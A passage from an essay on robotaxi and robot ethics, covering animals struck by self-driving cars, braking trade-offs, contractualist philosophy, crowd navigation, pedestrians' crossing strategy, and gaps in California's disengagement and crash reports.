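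On 3 October, Tesla extended the closing time of its Austin robotaxi service from 10 p.m. to 11 p.m. Musk said the main obstacle to running later was avoiding "grey kittens on grey tarmac in the dark". Lambert (2026) notes in *Musk explains why Tesla Robotaxi is not running at night* that the service ran until midnight when it opened in June 2025. Tesla's Austin robotaxis would have been off the road at the hour when KitKat died.

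Lambert argues that lidar, which Tesla does not use, would solve the problem. A camera needs light and enough contrast to separate an animal from the road. Lidar needs neither, so it can detect a grey kitten by its shape. Musk disagrees. Potter, in *Elon Musk Says Gray Kittens Are Grounding Tesla Robotaxis At Night*, quotes his claim that cameras can see "very well in the dark" when AI processes the light they collect. Potter points out that Musk's claim is about what the software might achieve, while the Austin timetable reflects what Tesla was prepared to do.

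Lambert is probably right about the kitten on the tarmac. But Waymo's cars had lidar when they hit KitKat and the dogs, so lidar is not a complete solution. A laser on the roof or the bumper can't reach an animal already under the car.

Tesla deserves some credit if pets are really the reason it closes early. It gave up night-time fares, whereas Waymo refused to suspend its Austin service at school-bus times. But Musk's explanation is also convenient. Potter reports that NHTSA was investigating 3.2 million Teslas over crashes in poor visibility, and a system that can't detect a kitten in the dark may also have trouble detecting a person in dark clothing.

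### Braking, swerving and the risk to people

Avoiding an animal can endanger people. A car that swerves may hit a cyclist, an oncoming vehicle or a tree, so road agencies commonly advise drivers to brake and stay in their lane. But the vehicle behind may then run into the car. German traffic law forbids drivers to brake hard without a compelling reason, and German courts have often decided that a small animal is not a compelling reason. A driver who brakes hard for a hedgehog may therefore have to pay for part of the damage.

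The size of this conflict depends on speed. Suppose a cat is sitting 20 metres ahead of a robotaxi and a car is following 10 metres behind. The robotaxi takes half a second to start braking. The driver behind takes one second to react and then brakes hard. In the table, hard braking is 7 m/s², as in the Santa Monica estimates, and gentle braking is 3.5 m/s².

| Robotaxi's speed and braking | What happens to the cat | What happens behind |
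| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 mph, hard | Car stops just in time | Following car hits it at about 15 mph |
| 30 mph, gentle | Car reaches the cat at 21 mph | Following car stays clear |
| 20 mph, gentle | Car stops about 4 metres short | Following car stays clear |

At 30 mph, the robotaxi can protect only the cat or the people behind, but at 20 mph it can protect both. The slower speed makes the passengers' three-mile trip take nine minutes instead of six. Driving that slowly everywhere for the sake of cats would be excessive. It is easier to justify on a narrow residential street at midnight, particularly since the car could also stop more easily for a person who steps out.

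Human drivers have good reason to follow a general rule against braking hard for animals, since they rarely have time to check the mirror first. The rule should be different for an automated car, which continuously senses the road behind it and can brake hard when nobody is following. If a manufacturer copied the human rule, its cars would kill some animals for no benefit to anyone.

In 2017, an ethics commission appointed by Germany's transport ministry published 20 rules for automated driving, which were early official guidance on the ranking. One rule gives human life top priority when the car cannot avoid a dangerous situation, and requires designers to accept damage to animals or property if this prevents injury to people. Another forbids ranking people by characteristics such as age, and forbids those who create the risks of travel from sacrificing people who are not involved. The child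 behind the SUV therefore has the same standing as the passenger, whatever equipment she carries.

Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving requires a car's accident-avoidance system to consider the importance of whatever is at risk, with human life first, and forbids it from weighing people by personal characteristics. EU technical rules from 2022 prohibit a fully automated vehicle from putting the lives of people inside it ahead of those outside. Both sets of rules cover people in much more detail than animals.

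The commission's ranking seems right for the situation it describes. Few people would accept a serious injury to a passenger to save a hedgehog. But the ranking applies only when the choice is between an animal and human injury, so it doesn't permit a company to kill animals to shorten a trip by three minutes. It also leaves open how much a designer should do to prevent the emergency. And because it puts animals and property in the same group, it doesn't settle whether a car should hit a fence or a dog when it can't avoid both. German civil law, by contrast, has stated since 1990 that animals are not things.

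The rule offers even less guidance on lawn mowers. Leaving a mower in its shed overnight puts no person in danger, so the only thing to weigh against the hedgehog's life is the owner's convenience.

### Whether an animal has to have something to offer

Connected cars decide who goes first by exchanging costs, and a child can't take part in that exchange. Some philosophers have defended a view of morality with the same structure. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier argues that moral rules are constraints that self-interested people would accept because everyone who accepts them is better off than without them. He assumes that the bargainers take no interest in one another's welfare. The view is attractive because it gives even a selfish person a reason to keep the agreement.

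Gauthier also proposed a way to divide the gains. Each party starts from what it would get without an agreement, and claims the most it could get from the gains it helps to produce. Its relative concession is the share of that possible improvement it gives up:

(claim − outcome) ÷ (claim − starting point)

The fair bargain makes the largest proportional concession as small as possible. Suppose two cars can save 12 seconds in total by cooperating, and one can use at most 8 of those seconds while the other can use all 12. The first should get 4.8 seconds and the second 7.2, so that each gives up 40% of the most it could use.

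A hedgehog contributes nothing to the gains from a robotic mower. Its claim is therefore the same as its starting point, and Gauthier's formula divides zero by zero. Under his theory, no outcome can be unfair to the hedgehog, because it has nothing to concede. Gauthier accepted this result and wrote that animals, along with unborn and severely disabled people, "fall beyond the pale of a morality tied to mutuality".

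Gauthier's justification for his rule against improving one's own position by making someone else worse off does not extend to hedgehogs, although the rule itself seems to protect them from an owner who mows at night for convenience. He argues that the rule makes people willing to cooperate on fair terms, and a hedgehog will not withhold its cooperation if the owner ignores the rule.

A defender of Gauthier can reply that he never told anyone to be cruel to animals. People who are fond of hedgehogs can protect them and bargain with mower owners on their behalf. Much of what has happened in Germany fits this description, as rescuers and voters pressed city councils for bans. KitKat got a public response in the same way. But this protection depends on how much people like the animal, so it works well for a hedgehog or a shop cat but badly for a toad.

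Gauthier's theory does better with children, but it doesn't protect all of them. A four-year-old will probably contribute a great deal when she grows up, so today's bargainers have some reason to keep her safe. Her parents would also refuse an agreement that put her in danger. But a child with a terminal illness may never contribute anything, and one without parents may have nobody to bargain for her. The appeal to parents also conflicts with the theory's assumption that bargainers don't care about each other. A robotaxi should brake just as hard for these children as for any other, which suggests that the ability to contribute isn't the reason to brake.

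The philosopher T. M. Scanlon starts from justification instead of advantage. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he argues that an act is wrong if it breaks any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject. A person can reject a principle because of the burden it puts on them, even if they have no power to resist it. Scanlon then considers whether a trustee could object on behalf of a being that cannot speak for itself, such as an animal, but he does not fully commit to the idea.

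The mower case is fairly easy to settle if a trustee represents the hedgehog. Allowing owners to run untested mowers at night could kill the hedgehog, while a ban would make owners mow by day, so the trustee's objection is much stronger than the owner's. The owner could still run a mower at night if it had proved safe. The same method gives a reasonable answer for robotaxis. A trustee could reject a rule that let them ignore cats, but the people in the following car could reject one that always required hard braking. Both could probably accept a rule to slow down where animals are likely and brake hard when nobody is close behind.

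Scanlon does not really need a trustee for a child, because he includes any being of a kind that is normally capable of weighing reasons, which covers infants and children with severe disabilities. But if a hedgehog can have a trustee, perhaps a beetle can too, and a beetle's trustee could object to almost any mowing. Scanlon's method needs a further argument about which creatures count and how much weight a small animal's life has against a human inconvenience. The trustee also has to judge what is good for the animal, and a mower manufacturer should not make that judgment.

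Martha Nussbaum thinks the trouble comes from treating justice as a contract. In *Frontiers of Justice* (2006), she argues that contract theories confuse the question of who makes the rules with the question of whom the rules are for. Only some beings can help draft a standard for lawn mowers, but that doesn't mean the standard should serve only them. She also rejects the idea that people owe justice only to those of roughly equal power, who can harm or help them. In her view, every creature that can feel and strive is entitled to a reasonable chance to live a life characteristic of its species.

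This explains most directly why running a dangerous mower at night is wrong. The hedgehog needs to forage after dark, and the owner has taken away its chance to do so safely for a small convenience. That is wrong whether or not hedgehogs are popular or the species is declining, and German courts read the ban on killing individual animals in much the same way. Likewise, a child is entitled to cross a street and grow up, whether or not she ever earns anything or carries a transmitter.

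Nussbaum's approach is less useful when entitlements conflict. A manufacturer could conclude from it that a cat's life and a passenger's safety both matter, but not how great a risk of whiplash in the car behind would justify letting the cat die. The German commission's ranking settles the extreme cases. In the cases between them, an engineer still has to choose a braking threshold, and the cat's interests will affect it only if a regulator or somebody at the company insists on including them.

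## Pedestrians and robots that always give way

Driving slowly to protect a cat delays a robotaxi's passengers by a few minutes, but giving way to every person who steps into the road can delay them much longer, because people can learn that the car will stop. A machine that always yields can also get stuck in a large crowd, even if nobody means to obstruct it.

### The freezing robot problem

Robots can get stuck in crowds, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem. In *Unfreezing the robot* (2010), Trautman and Krause described how, once a scene becomes complex enough, the planning software rates every path forward as unsafe and the robot stops.

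Uncertainty about where people will walk is part of the reason a robot stops in a crowd. Suppose its software predicts each person's movements separately, gives each person a 5% chance of entering the robot's path, and accepts only paths that are at least 90% likely to stay clear. With two people nearby, the path has a 90.25% chance of staying clear (0.95²), so the robot moves. With three people, the chance falls to 86%, and it stops. If better prediction cut each person's chance to 1%, the robot could move with up to ten people nearby.

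Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, argued that a robot can freeze even with a perfect forecast of each person's path. For example, if two people, each half a metre wide, walk side by side and evenly spaced down a corridor 2.4 metres wide, they leave three gaps of about 47 centimetres. A robot 60 centimetres wide cannot fit through any of them, so it has to stop or back away. A person of the same width would probably keep walking, because the other two would each move over by about seven centimetres to widen the middle gap.

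Trautman, Ma and colleagues, in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, built this mutual adjustment into the software. Their program predicts everyone's path together, including the robot's own. It starts with a separate prediction for each person, then multiplies the probability of each combination of paths by a factor for every pair at every moment:

1 − α · exp(−d / 2h²)

Here d is the distance between the pair, h sets the safety margin and α sets its strength. With α = 0.99, h = 0.5 and d in metres, the factor is 0.01 for paths that touch and 0.98 for paths two metres apart. The robot takes the first step of its path in the most probable combination, then observes what people do and recalculates. A combination in which the robot goes straight ahead while two people shift slightly can now be more probable than one in which it stops.

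The researchers tested a wheeled robot in a Caltech cafeteria in 488 runs over about three months. It had to travel six metres through crowds of five to thirty people going about their lunch. An operator stopped it if it came within a metre of someone and neither was making progress towards avoiding a collision. The researchers counted those runs as unsafe.

| What the software modelled | Runs | Unsafe runs | Estimate for the same mix of crowds |
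| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each person separately, with likely destinations | 126 | 63% | 63% |
| Mutual adjustment | 89 | 28% | 42% |
| Mutual adjustment and likely destinations | 108 | 19% | 32% |

The last column roughly corrects for crowd density, using the researchers' counts at each density. The methods that modelled mutual adjustment had a larger share of their runs in sparse crowds, which makes their uncorrected results look better. After the correction, the best method halves the share of unsafe runs instead of cutting it by two-thirds. That is still a large improvement, although some of the counts behind the estimate are very small.

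Trautman and colleagues also tested a simple robot that drove straight towards its goal and slowed or stopped for anyone in the way. Of the methods tested, this came closest to unconditional yielding. It was always safe, but above 0.55 people per square metre it stopped moving forward. Above 0.8, when people stood nearly shoulder to shoulder, all the other automated methods consistently failed too.

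The improvement depends on people making room for the robot, so they bear some of the inconvenience, though in a cafeteria it is small. They also have to notice the robot. Almost nobody in moderately dense crowds noticed the original version, so the researchers gave it a human-sized torso, a tablet for a face and a sun hat. An operator walking close behind the robot probably also influenced people.

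In newer simulations, people often don't make way for the robot. In *Diffusion Policies for Short-Horizon Planning in Robot Crowd Navigation* (2026), the simulated people avoid each other but do not react to the robot, so it can't gain by driving aggressively and relying on them to move. *Human-Human & Human-Robot Interaction Transformer (H2INT) for Robot Navigation* (2026) uses a similar test. Its best method reached the goal in 88% of runs among 30 people who never made way, and collided in the other 12%. Real people would have prevented many of those collisions by moving, but a designer shouldn't count on a toddler or a blind person to do so.

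Another approach is to follow people who are already heading where the robot needs to go. *HiCrowd* (2026) describes a robot that does this, and its developers ran it in a public museum and at Expo 2025 in Osaka. In their tests it froze much less than robots using other methods, though following a crowd is of little use to a robot that has to cross one. *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (2026) notes that many demonstrations in dense crowds do not report controlled crowd densities, so it is unclear whether the methods would work in denser crowds than those tested.

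### The crossing game

Unlike the cafeteria's customers, who had no reason to get in the robot's way, a pedestrian who wants to cross a road has a reason to make a car stop. *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) analyses this conflict as a version of chicken, the game in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses.

Suppose a pedestrian gains g by crossing now, loses L if the car hits her, and gets nothing by waiting. If the car yields with probability p, crossing is worth pg − (1 − p)L on average. She should therefore cross when

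p > L / (L + g)

With g = 1 and L = 100, the threshold is 100/101, or about 99.0%.

| Chance that the car yields | Average value of crossing | Best choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | −9.1 | Wait |
| 99% | −0.01 | Wait, but only just |
| 99.9% | +0.9 | Cross |
| 100% | +1 | Cross |

As p, the probability that the car yields, approaches 1, the size of the possible loss matters less. At p = 0.9999, the pedestrian should cross even if being hit would be 9,000 times as bad as waiting. If the car is certain to yield, any benefit from crossing is enough.

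The true ratio of loss to gain is far higher than 100. Forty years of life is about 126 million times as long as the ten seconds saved, so no sensible person would step in front of a fast, nearby car just because its manufacturer had a good reputation. The argument works best for slow traffic and for cars with plenty of room to stop. *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (Millard-Ball, 2016) includes that condition in its prediction that pedestrians will be able to cross "with impunity".

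Pedestrians' behaviour also depends on whether they can tell which cars are automated. If human drivers yield 90% of the time and robotaxis always do, a pedestrian who can't tell them apart shouldn't start stepping out in front of cars until robotaxis make up about 90% of traffic. But Waymo's cars are easy to recognise from the sensors on their roofs, so people could start stepping out in front of them long before then.

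The car's delay depends heavily on how many people do this. Suppose pedestrians reach a crossing at random, on average λ per second, and never wait, while the car needs a gap of c seconds between them to get through. The car then waits an average of (e^(λc) − λc − 1)/λ seconds. The table uses c = 5.

| Average time between pedestrians | Car's average wait |
| --- | --- |
| 20 seconds | 0.7 seconds |
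| 5 seconds | 3.6 seconds |
| 2 seconds | 17 seconds |
| 1 second | 142 seconds |

Always giving way to pedestrians causes almost no delay on a quiet street, but it can stop traffic altogether outside a stadium. A traffic light solves this by making pedestrians cross in groups, if they obey it.

Some of this delay would correct an existing unfairness. Millard-Ball points out that pedestrians on most streets now give way to cars even when they have the right of way, because a collision would hurt them far more than the driver. If robotaxis remove the fear of being hit, some of what looks like exploitation will be people using a right they already had. He sees two broad responses for planners, who could put up fences and punish jaywalking to keep cars moving, or turn dense districts into streets for walking and let cars drop people off at the edge.

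*Robotaxis Have a Bullying Problem*, an opinion piece from Changing Lanes, is more pessimistic about letting pedestrians cross at will and predicts that this will slow buses and emergency vehicles. Its preferred remedy is social disapproval, backed by a loud alarm or a remote operator's voice when someone blocks a car. That might embarrass an adult who is showing off, but an alarm could frighten a child or a confused person who didn't mean to block the car.

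### Evidence that people obstruct robots

The clearest evidence comes from a shopping centre in Osaka, where Dražen Brščić and colleagues studied how children treated a remotely operated robot called Robovie 2. IEEE Spectrum's *Children Beating Up Robot Inspires New Escape Maneuver System* describes the study. When somebody blocked the robot, it politely asked them to step aside, and if they refused, it went in the opposite direction. Groups of children without adults nearby repeatedly blocked it on purpose, and some then kicked and punched it.

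In interviews, 74% of the children called the robot human-like, and half thought their own behaviour was stressful or painful for it. Making a robot seem more human may therefore not protect it much.

The researchers then programmed the robot to estimate the risk of abuse from the length of the encounter, the density of the crowd and whether the people nearby were taller than 1.4 metres. When the risk was high, the robot moved towards taller people or a busier area. This reduced the abuse, but a robot meant to help shoppers might also move away from a well-behaved child or an adult in a wheelchair, because either could be under 1.4 metres.

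Evidence about robotaxis is harder to interpret. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) reports a complaint from San Francisco's mayor that Waymo's cars got stuck among crowds and traffic on 4 July and blocked key streets. Uber, a competitor, also blamed Waymo for the gridlock. Waymo replied that it had successfully served other large events, including World Cup games. The episode looks more like the freezing robot problem than deliberate obstruction, since a car can get stuck after a fireworks show without anyone trying to block it.

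Barmann also describes an attack in May, when two vandals shattered the windscreen of a stationary Waymo car with a passenger in the front seat. The passenger was trapped for about ten minutes and could neither sound the horn nor get Waymo's staff to move the car. Barmann doesn't explain why the car didn't move. If it was because people were standing close to it, the rule protected the attackers and kept the passenger trapped.

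Surveys suggest that some pedestrians would take advantage of vehicles that always give way. According to a review in *Wait or cross* (2026), 493 Australians reported a stronger intention to cross in front of automated vehicles than human-driven ones in risky situations, and thought doing so was less dangerous. Among 589 people surveyed in China, those who trusted automated vehicles more were more willing to cross. But respondents were reporting what they would do, and they might act differently at a real kerb.

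*Modeling Vehicle-Type-Specific Pedestrian Crash Avoidance Behavior in Safety-Critical Interactions* (2026) gives evidence for the opposite. It draws on 411 risky encounters between pedestrians and automated cars and 2,404 with human-driven cars. In these real encounters, pedestrians moved more slowly around automated cars, averaging 1.08 metres per second, compared with 1.28 around human-driven cars. The researchers then trained a model on each group and generated about 30,000 encounters of each type. In the generated encounters, pedestrians gave way in 46% of the avoidance events with automated cars and 37% of those with human-driven cars.

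The difference in speed is better evidence than the difference in yielding. When the car was fast and the pedestrian slow, simulated pedestrians gave way to automated cars slightly less often, in 74% of cases compared with 78%. When the pedestrian was fast and the car slow, the rates were almost identical. The overall gap in yielding may therefore come mostly from differences in how fast the cars and pedestrians were moving. The real encounters also come from a dataset released in 2021, when few pedestrians had had much chance to learn how robotaxis behave, and caution towards an unfamiliar car could easily wear off.

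### Predicting and displaying intentions

A robotaxi could save time by stopping only for people who intend to cross, and Waymo's software already tries to predict who does. Waymo's cars do not always give way to pedestrians. Planetizen's *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* reports that Geoffrey Fowler, a *Washington Post* columnist, recorded more than a dozen of them in one week failing to stop for him at a crosswalk.

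Slashdot's *Should Waymo Robotaxis Always Stop for Pedestrians in Crosswalks* reports that Waymo also said a car might decide not to stop if the cars beside it don't. A plausible safety reason is that a pedestrian who trusts the stopped car may walk into the path of one that is still moving. But Fowler objected that California law required Waymo's cars to stop, and Koopman, the critic of Waymo's record around school buses, agreed. Koopman suggested that they stop conspicuously for anyone standing in a marked crosswalk, which might encourage human drivers to do the same.

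Predicting whether pedestrians intend to cross can eliminate needless stops for people chatting at the kerb, but it can't prevent deliberate exploitation, since anyone can stop a car by making it obvious that they want it to stop. Pedestrians also bear the risk when a prediction is wrong. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation that found complaints about cars failing to yield and about close calls with people, including wheelchair users. Waymo said that the incidents were a tiny fraction of its millions of rides, but software that relies on posture and gait may do worse with people who don't walk, and an average across all rides would not show that.

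External displays address a different uncertainty, the pedestrian's doubt about what the car will do. Waymo (2024) describes icons on the dome above the roof that show pedestrians when the car is yielding. The icons help people who can see and understand them, and might save time if those people cross sooner. But in the crossing game, a reliable message that the car will yield raises p towards 1, which encourages people to step out.

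A display could instead show that the car will keep going. But a pedestrian who expects it to brake anyway can ignore the message. People may also distrust a message that the car is yielding, as the father in Noe Valley did when his daughter fell. Two people at opposite kerbs may both think the icon is meant for them when the car has detected only one.

### Moving assertively

The remaining way to reduce p is for the car to yield less often. Bindley reports in *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) that Waymo has tried to make its cars "confidently assertive". Chris Ludwick, a senior product director, told her that passive cars become disruptive and that the change was necessary to expand in San Francisco. One pedestrian said that a Waymo car began accelerating as soon as he had passed its front.

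A more assertive car is not necessarily more dangerous than a human driver. Streetsblog SF's *Report Waymo Surpasses the Way Too Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) describes a study in which Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. For all crashes, the reduction was 35% in San Francisco and 76% in Phoenix, though differences in police reporting may explain part of that gap. Crash figures also leave out pedestrians who are frightened or give up trying to cross.

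*Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026) tested a more formal version of assertiveness. In its model, a car and a pedestrian approach the same point and repeatedly choose to go fast or slow. Going slow loses time, but arriving together is worse for both. Each does best by becoming more likely to yield as they get closer, but never certain to. The small chance that the car won't yield gives the pedestrian a reason to let it pass.

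Soni and Fox tried this with 27 volunteers, who each crossed 20 times in front of a small electric vehicle. For safety, the vehicle moved at no more than 0.2 metres per second, and the volunteers had to take tiny steps to slow them down too. Pedestrians went first in 57% of the conflicts. The model fitted their behaviour best when arriving together was set to be only as bad as a three-second delay. The researchers suggest that people were avoiding the discomfort of a near miss, and that they trusted the safety operator to prevent a real collision.

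Assertiveness is less attractive for a vehicle that would do little harm, because it has to refuse to yield more often to deter pedestrians. In the crossing game with g = 1 and L = 100, a car can deter them by refusing about 1% of the time. If L is 3, it must refuse at least 25% of the time. A dangerous vehicle can refuse rarely, but the results are much worse when a pedestrian doesn't move.

The experiment did not include a vehicle that always yielded, so it can't show how much time assertiveness saves. The software could only choose between full and half speed, and an operator on board had to release a handle to stop the vehicle. The operator did this three times, and each time the volunteer admitted to deliberately testing the operator. They said they would have been less aggressive without an operator there to stop the vehicle, which is a small piece of direct evidence for Millard-Ball's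 prediction.

Creeping forward is reasonable when a crowd of adults can see the car and has room to step back, but it is a bad policy around someone who has fallen or cannot see the car. A designer could allow assertive driving only at very low speeds and require a full stop whenever a person fails to respond. People who learned this could still keep the car stopped by standing still, so some of the freezing problem would remain.

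### Devices and relay robots

A phone or beacon that broadcasts a pedestrian's position can help a car detect her earlier, but it doesn't determine who should go first. It may even encourage people to step into the road, since a car that detects them earlier can stop for them more reliably.

Devices could also divide pedestrians into two groups. Suppose cars yield to 99.9% of people who carry one and 98% of those who don't. With g = 1 and L = 100, people with devices should cross and everyone else should wait. But someone without a device may watch others cross safely and copy them, unaware that the cars were responding to their devices. A young child following an older sibling would be especially likely to make this mistake.

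*Multi-Robot Coordination in V2X Environments* (Arockiasamy and Vinel, 2026) proposes robots that detect people without devices and report them to connected cars by radio. The paper demonstrates part of the idea with a humanoid robot and a robot dog. The humanoid detected a pedestrian, gestured for her to stop and requested help. When the dog offered to assist, the humanoid told the pedestrian to follow the dog. It then turned to hold back traffic while the dog led her across.

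The researchers kept vehicles away for safety, so the robots had no traffic to hold back. In five trials, the robot dog received its instruction to escort the pedestrian in about 0.13 seconds on average, and the crossing took 21.6 seconds. The trials show that the robots could coordinate with each other, but did not test whether drivers or robotaxis would obey them. A single humanoid can also block traffic from only one direction.

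The researchers simulated the relay separately, on a grid of nine junctions with 20 vehicles and up to 100 pedestrians. The pedestrians carried no devices, and each robot could detect them within 15 metres. One robot covered 5–6% of the pedestrians' total walking time, and nine robots, one at each junction, covered 17–18%. These figures understate the benefit somewhat, because junctions are where pedestrians and cars meet most often. But the researchers assumed the robots detect everyone in range, and a car without a radio would not receive the warning.

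Relay robots, like Japan's roadside units, protect pedestrians only where somebody has paid for them, though the robots could move to a school crossing at fixed hours. In the simulation, even with a robot at every junction, people without devices spent more than 80% of their walking time outside the robots' range, where a car would have to detect them with its own sensors.

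## What disengagement reports show and leave out

A pedestrian without a device depends on a car's own sensors and software, and people outside the company have few ways to check how well these work. From 2014 to 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) collected one of the few public records. It required companies testing self-driving cars to report disengagements, which are times when a car dropped out of automated mode for safety reasons, usually because the safety driver took over.

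### What companies had to report

*Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, a rule in the California Code of Regulations that took effect on 16 September 2014, defines a disengagement as a deactivation of autonomous mode because the technology has failed or because safe operation requires it. If there is a test driver, the second reason applies only when safe operation requires the driver to take control immediately.

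Every company with a testing permit filed an annual report. For each disengagement, the report gave the type of road, who or what had ended automated driving, and a plain description of the cause. The California Code of Regulations listed weather, traffic, construction, emergencies and collisions among the facts to describe, but did not require companies to identify any other road user involved.

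The last published reports cover more than 9 million test miles between 1 December 2024 and 30 November 2025, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026). Companies did not have to report on simulations, tests on private roads or in other states, commercial deployment, or systems too limited to perform the whole driving task.

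That last exemption mattered most for people on the street. Waymo told The Frisc, a San Francisco news site, that most of its driving in California was commercial. So if a robotaxi misjudged a cyclist while carrying a paying passenger, there was no disengagement report.

The DMV says it did not design the reports for comparing companies, but people use them that way. In *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go ...*, Consumer Watchdog calculated that in the last year Zoox averaged 60,682 miles per disengagement, Waymo 19,234 and Nuro 646.

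Those averages depend on what each company counted. Waymo, for example, simulated what would have happened if the safety driver had not taken over, and left out cases in which nothing bad would have followed. Suppose two companies each drive 100,000 miles and each has 200 takeovers, of which simulations would show that ten were necessary. If one company reports all 200 and the other only the ten, the first averages 500 miles per disengagement and the second 10,000, although their cars drive equally well.

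The rule's wording arguably favours the second company, because safe operation did not require the other 190 takeovers. But California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, which explains the 2026 changes, describes the old rule as covering any deactivation, "including precautionary or routine interventions". Filtering by simulation is especially weak for pedestrians, because the result depends on an assumption about what the pedestrian would have done next. If the car's software was wrong about her, the simulation might be wrong in the same way.

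### The causes of disengagements in 2022 and 2023

The fullest classification of the reports comes from the US Department of Transportation. In *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)*, Khan, LeMaster and Najm (2024) analysed 14,778 disengagements from 2022 and 2023. They read each distinct description, assigned it a specific cause within one of seven categories, and counted how many reports used it. Companies reused sentences so often that only about 4% of the reports had distinct descriptions. Human drivers started 86% of the disengagements.

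| Category | Typical problem | 2022 | 2023 | Both years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prediction | Misjudging what another road user will do | 19% | 31% | 24% |
| Planning | Choosing a poor path or failing to yield | 29% | 8% | 21% |
| System | Hardware or software trouble | 12% | 24% | 17% |
| Perception | Missing or misreading an object, lane or traffic light | 21% | 13% | 17% |
| Control | Poor steering, braking or lane keeping | 7% | 17% | 11% |
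| Localization | An error in the map or the car's position | 11% | 6% | 9% |
| Outside the system | Construction, obstacles or other people's bad driving | 2% | 1% | 1% |

Khan and colleagues identified 38 causes, the most common of which was an incorrect estimate of what another road user would do, with 3,514 reports. It was the only cause in the prediction category.

Apple filed about 3,400 of the 3,514 reports that blamed prediction, the most common cause of disengagement. The total is therefore weak evidence that self-driving cars in general have trouble predicting what other road users will do. Apple filed 73% of all disengagement reports in 2022 and 49% in 2023, and prediction accounted for 25% and then 60% of Apple's reports. Apple abandoned its car project in 2024, so most of the prediction reports are about cars that are no longer being developed.

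A second analysis, Ward's *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), gives less independent support than it seems to. Ward used software to group the 2023 descriptions by topic and attributed 1,926 disengagements to incorrect predictions. That number equals about 60% of Apple's reports for the year, so Ward was probably counting mostly the same ones.

The figures also changed too much from year to year to be a reliable guide to how the cars drove. Reports of a car failing to yield to another road user fell from 1,003 in 2022 to 73 in 2023. The cars are unlikely to have improved that much in a year. Khan and colleagues suggest that new companies and changes in wording could explain such differences, and noticed that companies had changed the prompts their safety drivers used to describe disengagements.

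Reusing standard descriptions may also have hidden other people's role. In 2022, causes outside the automated system made up about 18% of the distinct descriptions but only 2% of the reports. This suggests that report writers mentioned other road users and road conditions more often when they wrote an individual description than when they reused a standard one.

### Pedestrians, cyclists and animals in the reports

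None of the 38 causes is specific to pedestrians, cyclists or animals. One covers failing to detect a car, but failing to detect a child would presumably count as "inaccurate object detection", as would failing to detect a traffic cone. Khan and colleagues had planned a category for how the cars communicated with other road users, especially vulnerable ones, but dropped it because the descriptions contained too little information.

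They then looked for driving situations in the few 2022 descriptions that were detailed enough, and found 12 of the 36 that federal researchers use to classify crashes. Six of the 36 involve a pedestrian, a cyclist or an animal. Only one of those six, a pedestrian walking alongside the road, appeared in the reports.

Most descriptions do not identify who was there, so test cars may have had more trouble with cyclists or animals than the reports show. One team of researchers found the 2021 reports so ambiguous that it also watched more than ten hours of video from road tests. Ward describes another team that tried to turn the reports into virtual test scenarios and found that many lacked enough information to reconstruct what had happened.

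The type of road gives a small clue about which road users the cars mispredicted. Ordinary streets, where cars meet most pedestrians and cyclists, accounted for about 60% of the 2022 disengagements that had a recorded location, but only 24% in 2023. Most of the rest were on freeways and other major roads. The share of mispredictions rose that year, so the increase could easily have more to do with merging cars than with people on foot.

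The reports also do not record whether the other party carried a V2X radio. Very few American vehicles had one, so nearly all the road users the software misjudged probably did not. The software encountered connected vehicles so rarely that we cannot tell from the figures whether it would have predicted them any better.

A takeover also does not show that the car would have hurt anyone. Companies told safety drivers to take over if they had any doubt. According to Ward, a study of reports up to January 2017 found one accident for every 178 disengagements. Khan and colleagues cite figures for the period up to November 2018 that work out to one crash for every 1,290. Two companies filed about 147,000 of the 159,840 disengagements in that longer period, so the ratio reflects how much they reported more than how dangerous a disengagement was.

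The reports can also miss real danger. If a pedestrian avoids a collision by jumping back before the safety driver reacts, there may be no takeover to report.

### Gaps in the crash reports

A crash report should be clearer than a disengagement report, because the company has to describe what its car hit. *Collision Patterns and Reporting Blind Spots in 970 California Autonomous Vehicle Crash Reports* (Alam, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to answer 25 questions about each crash from reports dated between October 2014 and March 2026. The model was told to leave an answer blank if it was less than 50% confident.

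The other party was a vehicle in 901 cases, a cyclist in 14, a pedestrian in three, a skateboarder in one and an animal in one. In 46 cases the analysis could not identify the other party. The animal count looks too low. The Frisc found a Waymo report about a raccoon, and a 2023 collision in which a Waymo car with a safety driver at the wheel killed a dog was probably reportable too. One of these incidents may be among the 46 unidentified cases.

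The state's crash reports also left out commercial driving, so the small numbers do not show that self-driving cars rarely hit people or animals. The DMV told The Frisc that Waymo did not have to report the death of KitKat, the shop cat, or that of the dog hit in November 2025. Waymo also filed no state report about a cyclist who was injured in February 2025 when she hit a robotaxi's open door, according to her lawsuit. All three incidents were in the federal database. Waymo did report hitting the raccoon, which happened during a disengagement with a person at the wheel, but The Frisc could not establish why the company reported that collision and not the others.

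Even when there is a report, it usually lacks the details needed to judge how the car treated the other party. The self-driving car's speed was missing in 76% of cases and the other party's speed in 88%. Without the self-driving car's speed, nobody can tell whether it was going slowly enough to stop. Alam and colleagues scored the reports 0.97 out of 1 for broad context, such as the type of crash, but only 0.48 for finer details such as speed and lane position.

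Those scores are approximate. Some finer details, such as how busy the street was, came from an online search rather than the report. The extracted information about how the vehicles moved was also inconsistent in 71% of cases, which Alam and colleagues think was partly due to errors in their own software.

The companies write the reports, although they can attach one from the police. According to the analysis, the companies blamed the other road user in 83% of cases. They were probably often right, since the most common crash was a vehicle hitting a stopped self-driving car from behind. But an injured pedestrian cannot submit her own version. Cruise, a robotaxi company that has since closed, paid a $500,000 fine for filing a false report about a crash that severely injured a pedestrian.

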